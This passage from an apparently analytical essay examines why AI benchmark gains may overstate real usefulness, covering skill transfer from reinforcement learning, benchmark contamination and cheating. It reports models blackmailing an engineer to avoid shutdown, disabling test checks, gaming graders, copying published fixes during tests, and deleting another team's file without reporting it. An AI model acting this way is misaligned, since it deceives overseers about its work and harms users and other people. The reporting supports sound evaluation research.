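Results from other experiments conflict, even for closely related subjects. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) finds that training in mathematics helps with puzzles but often makes models worse at programming. *When Domains Interact* (2026) finds that the order of training matters. A model trained on science answered 38.3% of science questions correctly, but further training in mathematics cut that to 25.4%. A model trained on mathematics and then science reached 40.8%.

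*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) ranks mathematics among the least transferable of six subjects, in experiments on models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights. The researchers wrote a program that gave more training time to the subjects that helped the others most. This raised average accuracy across 14 benchmarks by 1.6 to 2.8 points over the alternatives they tried. This modest improvement suggests that developers could get skills to carry over more just by changing how they divide training time among subjects.

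Skills trained by reinforcement learning have clearly carried over in some cases. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved performance in algebra by 21.8%, even though the model learned little about the games. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), a model with 14 billion weights that was trained by reinforcement learning on 47,000 mathematics problems also did somewhat better in other subjects, while supervised fine-tuning often made models worse at tasks that required no reasoning.

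*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how easy it is to overestimate such gains. A model was trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then given standard mathematics tests. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 13% to 65%, but supervised fine-tuning alone had already raised it to 55%, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to present answers in a form the grader could read. On GSM8K, where the original model had no trouble with the format, accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, and this 5-point gain is a better estimate of what carried over than the 52-point gain on MATH.

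One explanation for the mixed results is that RL mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) finds that mathematics, programming and science all benefit from RL in other subjects, but logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables barely do. It suggests that the first group is better represented in pretraining text. This fits Pachocki's description of RL as elicitation. It also means that RL on other tasks is unlikely to help a model with a firm's private procedures, which no pretraining text describes.

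### Agents in an unfamiliar environment

Training an agent in one environment and testing it in another with different tools and goals comes closer to the demands of office work. Xi and colleagues did this with each of their five environments. Liu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, did it with four, using a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They ran the experiment once with little preparation and once after supervised fine-tuning on examples from three of the environments. The table averages the results across environments and divides the second column by the first to get *t*.

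| Experiment | Average gain in the training environment | Average change in the others | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, 3 billion weights | +50.7 points | +3.3 points | 0.07 |
| Xi and colleagues, 7 billion weights | +41.5 points | +3.4 points | 0.08 |
| Liu and colleagues, little preparation | +35.6 points | −9.5 points | −0.27 |
| Liu and colleagues, after fine-tuning | +36.3 points | −4.4 points | −0.12 |

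In the toy model, even a poor *t* was 0.2. Here it is below 0.1, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments the agents got worse at other work. The two groups' results may differ partly because Liu and colleagues first gave their model some practice in the online shop, so it had a skill to lose. After training on a box-pushing puzzle, the model's success rate in the shop fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, while the fine-tuned version's fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. But fine-tuning made the model more likely to lose skills that the examples didn't cover.

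Individual results varied much more than these averages. Training with the search engine raised the score of Xi and colleagues' larger model by 15 points at searching and 18 points in the online shop, because the model learned to search for the important details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training in a simple grid world cut its shop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. The grid world listed the available actions at every step, and the model seems to have learned to depend on that list.

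The box-pushing puzzle preserved other skills better than the more realistic household simulation did, so realism did not determine how useful a training environment was. Liu and colleagues think it helped that the puzzle gave the model a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. To test part of this, they added irrelevant details to the training, such as the colour of a wall. An agent trained in the shop with these details succeeded at 17.8% of household tasks, compared with 10.8% without them and 25.8% before any shop training.

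That result matters for the imitation websites and office programs that developers buy. A model trained on a tidy copy of a spreadsheet program may learn to rely on its tidiness, and clutter is easy to add. Liu and colleagues describe the problem much as Sutskever does, saying that developers typically train agents on a narrow range of tasks and that agents with strong leaderboard results can still disappoint users.

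### When Anthropic trained on cases like the test

None of these experiments involved a model that firms would buy today. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with commercial models, though it concerned conduct rather than skill. The evaluation puts a model in a fictional dilemma in which it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude 4 models sometimes did.

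The researchers first trained against the evaluation. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of dilemmas like those in the evaluation and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model behaved well. The rate of bad behaviour only fell from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the model also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it down to about 1%. But separate audits of other kinds of misbehaviour did not show the same improvement.

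They then trained the model on examples less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. This produced the same improvement on the evaluation with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and the best overall result on the audits.

Anthropic trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the evaluation. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. This is a documented case of a large developer training on tasks that resemble a specific evaluation, and the testimony about targeted training includes no such case. However, Anthropic was trying to correct a fault, not to impress customers, and it reported the drawback itself.

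The result supports Sutskever's account only indirectly. Claude presumably already knew how to refuse to blackmail someone, so the training only had to change which action it chose. A model that can't value a company has to learn how, and advice about company valuation might not be enough to teach it. Conduct may therefore carry over more easily than skill. In addition, most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning rather than RL, although Kutasov and colleagues say that RL on the same situations had similar effects.

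One of their findings did come from RL. Most of Anthropic's safety environments had been plain conversations. The researchers added descriptions of tools irrelevant to the user's request and varied the instructions. Training in these altered environments substantially reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas, where the model does use tools. As with the irrelevant details that Liu and colleagues added, a little variety in training seems to have made a difference in situations well outside the training environments.

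### Amodei's comparison with GPT-2

Dario Amodei thinks that enough variety in RL training will solve the problem. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared RL today with pretraining before 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of text, much of it fan fiction as he remembers it, and getting better at predicting that text didn't help much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a much wider range of web pages and began to generalise. It could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though nobody had trained it to do that.

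Amodei expects RL to follow the same path as developers add more kinds of task. On this view, developers build environments for Slack or Excel to widen the training until the model can handle tools it has never seen. That would answer Patel's question of why they build them if models will soon learn as people do.

The small experiments offer some support for training agents in varied environments. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent in the online shop alone, it improved by 7 points in a crafting game it had never played. When they also trained it in a second environment, it improved by at least 10 points in that game, whichever environment they added. They also found that agents could train in all five environments one after another with little loss of earlier skills. But variety didn't always help, as adding the grid world lowered the agent's performance in the shop.

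Training on a wide range of material also costs much more in RL than it did in pretraining. OpenAI could collect web pages for GPT-2 almost for free. If each RL task costs $3,400, including computing, as in the earlier example, a million tasks would cost $3.4 billion. Large developers could afford that, but a million tasks would still be a tiny sample of the world's work compared with the text of the internet.

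Patel objected that Amodei was most confident about tasks with checkable answers, which would be odd if models generalised well. Amodei replied, without giving figures, that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't. His company sells these models, but he can see results that outsiders can't, so his claim deserves some weight. He was a little less sure about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, and he allowed that skills might carry over only partly.

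### Proofs of open problems

AI's results in mathematics since that interview are the most impressive evidence that models can go beyond their training. When AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, nobody knew the solution beforehand, so the AI could not have memorised it, and no developer could have trained a model on a slightly altered version. Competition problems and open problems are both mathematics, but open problems are much harder. The best models have progressed from easy problems to hard ones, which Chen and colleagues' small models failed to do.

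It is less clear that RL is responsible. Pachocki says OpenAI's groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with better pretraining. The proofs show what the whole system can do, but not whether a skill came from RL or was already in the base model.

Mathematics also has an advantage over most work because proofs can be checked. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. If it makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, and a program can check them all to find a correct proof. Suppose the same model writes 1,000 plans for reorganising a hospital, each with a 0.5% chance of being good. Probably about five will be good, but nobody can identify them without trying the plans in a hospital.

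A model's proof of an open problem is therefore strong evidence that its skill carries over to harder work of the same kind. It would be evidence that the skill carries over to hospital plans only if the ability to find proofs also improved the model's judgement about which plan would work. *Transferability for General Reasoning* gives some reason to doubt that it does, since it found that mathematics carried over less than most subjects, though only in very small models.

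Some work can be only partly checked. Simulations and tests can't prove that a chip design or a piece of software is right in every respect, but they can rule out many bad versions. A model's skill at mathematics could be valuable in such work even if it never spread further, because engineers could use the model to generate many candidates and then test them.

### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

High scores on unfamiliar tasks may not settle whether trained skills carry over to other work. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's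 review of Astra.

The rise may reflect general progress. A model that got better at exploring, remembering what it tried and revising its guesses would do better both at these games and with a firm's unfamiliar software. Both require more than memorised knowledge of mathematics or law.

Targeted training could produce the same rise. Simple games are cheap to build, a program can score them, and developers had about eight months to make thousands of their own, which they could do even if the test games were kept secret. The official games would be new to a model trained on these, but similar in kind. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that such practice could help nearly as much as practice on the official games.

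No public evidence shows whether OpenAI trained Astra on such games. The two November scores can't settle the question, because they came from the same model with different software around it. That software made a difference of almost 30 points, which makes it harder to tell how much of the rise since March came from the models themselves.

### What small models can show about large ones

The experiments on different subjects and environments all used models with no more than 32 billion weights, and most had fewer than 10 billion. The models usually trained on one subject at a time. The models that firms buy are probably much larger and have trained in a huge range of environments, so the values of *t* in the table may be too low for them.

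Making a model larger may not by itself help its skills carry over to other work. Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of the same models and found that the larger ones improved more in the subjects they had trained on than in others. This gap also widened early in training. But they compared only a few model families, and the coding model that gained 25 points both in programming and outside it was one of the larger versions.

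Score gains in small models can also be misleading about what RL has taught them. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the baselines that many RL papers use. They cite a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points when training rewarded answers at random, and by 24.6 points when it rewarded wrong ones. The model can't have learned mathematics from random rewards, so RL must have drawn out something it could already do, such as setting out its working or giving the answer in the expected form.

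A gain in an unrelated subject could have the same cause, in which case no skill has carried over. This is a reason to be careful with positive results from Qwen models, including some of Xi and colleagues'. It is less of a problem for the Oracle Performance Gap, because Chen and colleagues also found very small gaps with a Llama model. It is also less of a problem for the losses Liu and colleagues measured, which were in Llama too.

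The most informative experiment would be to train several copies of one large model, each in a different number of environments, and test them all on unrelated work. If Amodei's argument is right, *t* should rise steadily with the number of environments. Only a large developer could afford this experiment, and none appears to have published one.

It is well established that skills trained by reinforcement learning carry over to new questions of the same kind. So far, they have carried over unevenly to harder problems in the same field. For different kinds of work, the best guess is that large models keep more of the gain than the small agents did but still lose much of it. In Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work, the best models were better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. Incomplete carry-over would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if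 judgement were harder to learn.

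## How much of a score comes from leaked answers and cheating

A model can pass a test because its training data included the answers, or because it looked them up or fooled the grader during the test. Its score then overstates what it can do even on tasks exactly like those in the test. This differs from a model whose skills carry over poorly to other tasks, because that model's score still reflects what it can do on the tasks it practised.

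Suppose three models fix the same bug in a public software project. Model A reproduces a fix that programmers published years ago, which was in its training data. Model B finds that fix on the web during the test and copies it. Model C was trained on thousands of similar bugs and works out the fix itself. All three pass, but only Model C is likely to pass again on a similar bug with no published fix. Its score accurately measures its skill, though that skill may be narrow.

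Model A benefits from contamination, while Model B cheats, which is a form of reward hacking. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe another way to cheat, which they call grader gaming. They searched for examples in the records of past evaluations at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where they work. In one, a model disabled the checks inside a set of tests so that the tests would pass. In another, a model that was supposed to exploit a particular security flaw crashed the server instead, and the grader counted this as a success.

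### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is especially open to contamination because its 500 tasks come from public software projects. The bug reports and fixes are on the web, where AI developers collect training text. OpenAI, which created the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: flawed tests, which lower scores, and leaked answers, which raise them.

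The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. For example, one bug report describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests also cover two other faults that the programmers fixed at the same time.

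These flaws lower scores. They affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task would score about 84%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting that isn't requested in the bug report. The model's written reasoning included the setting's name and the approximate software version that introduced it, information that appears in the published release notes.

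OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification code. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the most serious cases for this.

The audit leaves little doubt that answers had leaked, but it doesn't show how much the leak raised anyone's score. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, and a model that had memorized a fix might have solved the task without it. The 31 almost impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points, which is a rough estimate of the leak's effect. Some successes on those tasks may have been lucky guesses, and memorization may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

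OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination, but later withdrew that advice too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The software engineers who reviewed suspicious tasks put the figure at 34.1%. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault they named most often was tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

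That leaves 24.7% of tasks with other faults, which mostly make a task harder to pass. A model that solved every other task would score 75.3%, but the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models must have passed some tasks that should have been very hard to pass honestly. They may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code or found the answers.

### Looking up the fix during the test

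Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, found that the leading model Claude Opus 4.8 often looked up the answers to SWE-bench Pro tasks. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor built an AI agent to read the records of 731 of the model's attempts. The agent saw the task and everything the model did, but not whether the attempt passed.

In 57% of the runs, Opus 4.8 found the published fix or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's stored history, which in Cursor's copies still contained the later change that fixed the bug. SWE-bench has since removed that change from its own copies. 63% of the attempts that passed had retrieved the fix.

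Cursor ran the benchmark again after removing the project history and blocking the web, except for sites that supply software packages. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. In the original runs, 63% of the model's passes had used a retrieved fix, which amounts to about 55% of all tasks. Since the score fell by only 14.1 points, the model could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without the published answer.

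Cursor made the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Benchmark and model | Score with open access | Score with access closed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

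Cheating can make progress look faster than it is. Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than the older Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual with open access, but only 6.0 points higher with access closed, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared.

Cursor has a commercial interest here because it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative to public ones. But it had no obvious commercial reason to publish that its own model, Composer 2.5, lost more on SWE-bench Pro than any other model in the study.

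The size of the drop is less certain than its existence. Blocking the web also cuts a model off from documentation it could legitimately use, so some of the drop may not come from cheating. Models also tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Jain gives no error rate for the agent that classified the runs, but copying a published fix is fairly easy to recognise. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting reward hacking in clear cases.

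Superconductor, a company that compares coding agents, saw a similar change in its rankings. Its top agent, which ran Grok 4.5 in Cursor's software, fell to eighth place once it could no longer access solutions through the project history. GPT-5.4 had not retrieved a solution in any run, even before that access was removed. Hamin and Edelman found much less cheating in CAISI's past runs of SWE-bench Verified, where models succeeded by looking up newer code in at least 0.1% of runs and by gaming the grader in at least 0.2%. The amount of cheating evidently depends heavily on the model and on what it can access during the test.

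Looking for an existing fix is sensible at work, but most bugs in a firm's private code have no published fix. A score that depends on finding one is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will fix bugs in that code.

### How often different models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measures how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

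Small differences between models mean little, because Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But sampling error can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

Astra and Fable 5.2 have the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and both are among the models that cheat least in Gray Swan's scenarios. This counts against the idea that cheating explains the highest scores. Gray Swan's cheating rates don't show how much cheating adds to a benchmark score, though, since an agent may cheat at something it could have done honestly.

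*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, also reports no clear link between capability and cheating. Every model it analysed on cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI thinks cheating depends more on the details of a model's training than on its general ability. It reads its test records by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published scores. AISI adds that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

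Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, because it rewards whatever the grader accepts. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend of such training, to about 64%, which would have put it ahead of much larger models. The developers became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump, and they found that the model was exploiting a loophole.

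Cheating also makes a model less useful at work, because the user receives something that only looks finished. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported it.

Even a low rate of cheating can be a problem for someone who uses agents all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's claim that agents meet such opportunities to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. If an agent meets 20 a day and cheats independently at 4.1% of them, it has a 57% chance of cheating at least once that day. At 0.8%, the chance is 15%. Asking the agent afterwards can't replace checking its work, because AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

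### Testing a model on a private twin

Blocking the web during a test stops a model from looking up answers, but not from using answers it memorised in training. To estimate the combined effect, evaluators can write unpublished tasks of the same kind and difficulty as those in a public benchmark. A model that scores much higher on the public tasks than on the new ones has probably benefited from leaked answers.

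The new tasks may also just be harder. An evaluator can allow for this with a control group, such as programmers who have seen neither set and can't look up the answers. If *M* is the model's score and *C* is the control group's, the estimate is

inflation = (*M*ₚᵤᵦₗᵢ꜀ − *M*ₚᵣᵢᵥₐₜₑ) − (*C*ₚᵤᵦₗᵢ꜀ − *C*ₚᵣᵢᵥₐₜₑ)

Suppose a model scores 85% on 200 public tasks and 75% on 200 private ones, while the programmers score 70% and 66%. The model's score falls by ten points and the programmers' by four, so the estimated inflation is six points.

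With only 200 tasks in each set, that estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Reducing it to three points would take 16 times as many tasks, or 3,200 in each set. Few evaluators have the resources to write that many good programming tasks, so a private twin can reveal a large leak much more easily than a small one. Cursor's method has less of this problem because it used the same tasks both times.

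A few tasks may be enough to reveal a very large leak. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, but none of ten recent ones. Unless the recent problems were much harder, GPT-4 must have relied heavily on having seen the older ones.

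Comparisons of more recent models are less clear-cut. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI tested four models on SWE-bench Verified and on PortBench, a private benchmark that it built. In PortBench tasks, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
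| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 points |

DeepSeek's 30-point difference may not be a sign of leaked answers, since GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, has an even larger one. A simpler explanation for both is that PortBench seems to separate strong models from weak ones better than SWE-bench Verified, where flawed tests limit the best models' scores and most models can solve the easier tasks. The two benchmarks also involve different kinds of work, so they aren't closely matched.

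CAISI's evaluation shows that a developer can make a model look better by choosing which benchmarks to report, even if no answers have leaked. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was about level with American models released two months earlier, but on the set CAISI had fixed in advance, it was about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

Private benchmarks also require users to trust whoever runs them. An organisation that sells services to AI developers might favour its clients, and outsiders can't inspect the questions. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing what the benchmark measures and the evidence for that, as the makers of the American SAT exam do. Keeping questions secret is harder with AI than with students, because testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to its developer's computers. The developer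 could store them, and they could end up in its next model's training data.

### Why a private twin misses targeted training

Comparing a model's score on a public benchmark with its score on a private twin, whose answers haven't leaked, can reveal whether leaked answers raised the public score. The comparison can miss targeted training, which doesn't require leaked answers. Experiments on practice questions of the same kind suggest that training a model on thousands of tasks like those in the public benchmark will raise both scores by about the same amount.

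The toy model of targeted training shows how much a private twin can miss. When only a fifth of the gain carried over to other work, the AI model scored 80% on evaluation-like tasks and 64% on other work. Suppose memorised answers then raise its public score to 85%. It still scores 80% on the private twin, so the evaluator correctly reports five points of inflation. But a buyer who expected 85% on other work would see a shortfall of 21 points, and the twin doesn't measure the other 16.

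Grader gaming can also escape detection, because evaluators often reuse the same kind of grader for their private tasks.

| Source of the extra points | Effect of using new private tasks | Effect of blocking the web and project history |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Score falls | None |
| Answers found during the test | Score falls | Score falls |
| Gaming a weak grader | None, if the new grader has the same weakness | Usually none |
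| Targeted training | None | None |

A model may score very differently on a public benchmark and a private one of another kind, such as PortBench, for any of these reasons or because one is harder. A small difference is easier to interpret. GPT-5.5 did almost as well at rewriting private programs as at fixing public bugs, which is hard to explain if its public score came mainly from leaked answers or from practice that helped only with bug fixing.

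### How much of the gap this can explain

The 14- and 21-point losses that Cursor measured on SWE-bench Pro are the best guide to how large the effect can get. A loss of 14.1 points from 87.1% means that a buyer who relied on the public score would get about 16% fewer successes than expected. For Composer 2.5, the shortfall would be 28%. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. In programming, at least, the gap between scores and usable output seems to come more from poor work done without cheating than from cheating.

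Most of the improvement in scores would also remain after correcting for cheating. The best result on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months. If 14 points of the final score came from published fixes and none of the first score did, the rise without them would still be 43 points.

AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem could not have come from a leaked answer, because the problem had no known solution. Results like this rule out the idea that the models' apparent ability in mathematics is mostly an illusion, though they don't show that every benchmark score is free of leaks and cheating.

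Leaked answers and cheating probably explain only a small part of the gap between scores and economic impact, though they can mislead a firm choosing a model. Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 by about three points on SWE-bench Multilingual when the models could access the published fixes. After Cursor blocked that access, Opus 4.6 led by more than four points.

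## Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Evaluators can test whether a model is copying answers by cutting off its access to them. But no single change to a test will separate the four main explanations of the lag, because most of the evidence so far fits more than one. For example, when the best models failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, the reason may have been that they were trained on overly tidy tasks, or just that they had no colleague to answer their questions.

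The table shows what to expect if each explanation were the whole story. "Either" means that the explanation is compatible with both results.

| Observation | Targeted training | Benchmarks leave out much of the job | Poor reliability and no learning on the job | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National productivity barely moves while scores rise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experts reject much of the work that passes automatic tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
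| An unchanged model becomes more valuable for years | No | No | No | Yes |
| Models improve much faster on tasks developers train on than on equally hard ones they ignore | Yes | No | No | No |
| Evaluation-like training raises the evaluation score but barely helps with other work | Yes | Either | Either | Either |
| Firms with few barriers to adoption gain a lot | Only if their work resembles the training | Only if their work resembles the benchmarks | No | Yes |
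| Scores on a benchmark that includes the missing parts of the job predict firms' gains | No | Yes | No | No |
| A model that retains users' corrections becomes far more useful, though its scores stay the same | No | No | Yes | No |

National productivity, the measure that gets the most attention, can't distinguish the four explanations because they all predict that it will stay flat. Experts' rejections are evidence that adoption lag doesn't fully explain the gap, but they don't distinguish among the other three explanations.

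The four tests below mostly distinguish adoption lag or targeted training from the other explanations. Separating poor reliability from gaps in benchmarks would require a benchmark that includes what current ones leave out, or a model that retains corrections.

### Keeping the model fixed

If slow adoption is the main obstacle, a model should become more valuable for years after its release, as firms rearrange their work around it. To test this, researchers could recruit a few hundred firms, randomly choose half of them to use a single model for three years, and give the other half every new model as it came out. The single model would be open-weight, so that firms could keep a copy that its developer couldn't change or withdraw. The researchers would compare both groups' output per hour with that of similar firms outside the study.

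If output per hour at the firms with the fixed model is 2% above the comparison group after six months and 8% above it after three years, most of the gain came from learning to use the same model. If their lead stays at 2% while the firms with newer models reach 8%, the old model was limiting their gains. A short study could mislead, because productivity may dip at first while staff reorganise (the productivity J-curve).

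The main confound is the agent harness, the software around the model, which keeps improving even if the model doesn't. A different harness raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by almost 30 points, so the researchers would have to freeze the harness as well as the model. They would also have to account for what the firms had learned. A firm that spends three years finding out which jobs not to give the model will get more value from it, but that gain wouldn't show that the model was good enough from the start.

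Recruiting firms would also be difficult, because few would agree to use an old model for three years while their competitors upgraded, and those that did might have little use for a better one. METR's developer trials can't replace this study, because both the tools and the developers' experience with them changed between trials.

### Comparing trained tasks with neglected ones

If targeted training explains the gap, models should improve most on the tasks developers build training environments for. To test this, researchers would need pairs of tasks matched on how long they take a person, how often an older model completes them, and how well a program can grade them. One task in each pair would be something developers train on, such as filling in a common US tax form, and the other would be something they have probably ignored, such as filling in the equivalent form from a small country.

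If an older model completes 30% of both the trained and the neglected kinds of task, and a newer one completes 70% of the trained kind and 45% of the neglected kind, the gains are 40 and 15 points. The 25-point difference is the estimated effect of choosing one kind of task over the other. A difference near zero would mean either that skills carry over well between the two kinds or that the improvement had another cause, such as better pretraining. In both cases, targeted training would explain little of the lag.

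Developers don't choose tasks at random, which confounds the comparison. They look for work that is easy to grade and likely to respond to training, so two tasks that are equally hard for today's model may not be equally easy to improve on. The small country's tax rules also appear less often in pretraining text. Researchers could get around some of this by using the dates when developers started buying each kind of environment, which the companies that sell them know. If developers started buying customer-support environments in a particular month, scores on customer support should start rising faster than scores on similar work soon afterwards.

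In one suggestive case, Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, but the fourth, WeirdML V2, did not. WeirdML V2 is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools. Epoch AI suggests the difference may be because developers haven't focused their RL on this kind of setup. But the restrictions could also explain it, since a model that works by running tools and trying again has little chance to do so here.

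### Changing one training run

A developer could measure carry-over directly by training three copies of the same large model. The first gets the usual mix of RL environments. The second gets the same amount of training, but with 5% of the mix replaced by environments that closely resemble a chosen evaluation. The third gets the usual mix without the 5% that was replaced. The developer then scores all three on the evaluation and on unrelated work, which people judge.

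The third copy controls for the main confound, which is that new environments displace other training. If the second copy got worse at unrelated work, the cause might be the practice it missed. Comparing the second copy with the third isolates the effect of the evaluation-like tasks.

If those tasks add ten points on the evaluation and eight on unrelated work, aiming at the evaluation does little harm. If they add ten on the evaluation but only one on unrelated work, Sutskever's mechanism also works in a large model, as it does in the small ones researchers have tested. The unrelated work must be very different from the evaluation, not just a private version of it, because Chen and colleagues found that nearly all of the gain carries over to new questions of the same kind.

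The experiment would need a lot of human judging. With 400 unrelated tasks and a success rate around 60%, the difference between two copies has a margin of error of about seven points. In the toy model of targeted training, the gain on other work was 16 points if carry-over was good and four if it was poor. So 400 tasks would be enough to tell good carry-over from poor, but not poor carry-over from none. Part of any gain might come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form, so the judges should ignore presentation where they can.

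Even a clear result would show only that targeting evaluations can produce a gap between scores and usefulness. Whether it has produced the present gap depends on what companies put in their training mixes.

### What only the developers know

Outsiders could run the experiment with a fixed model and make a fair attempt at comparing tasks. They depend on developers for the rest, because only developers know their training mixes, why they added an environment, and how a model's scores changed when they added it. Developers also know how much each customer uses each version of a model, which would show whether customers who stay with an old version keep finding more uses for it.

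The data Anthropic showed METR in the autumn of 2026 gives an idea of how much a developer records. METR's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and RL, the compute used for training in different fields, and surveys of how much each team thinks AI helps.

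Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. A training mix is at least as sensitive, but a developer could let an outside evaluator report how much of a gain carried over to unrelated work without naming any training environments.

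### Looking where adoption is easiest

AI companies probably face fewer barriers to adoption than any other firms. Their staff understand the models, use them before anyone else can, and don't need persuading. If adoption lag explains most of the missing impact, these companies should already be getting large gains.

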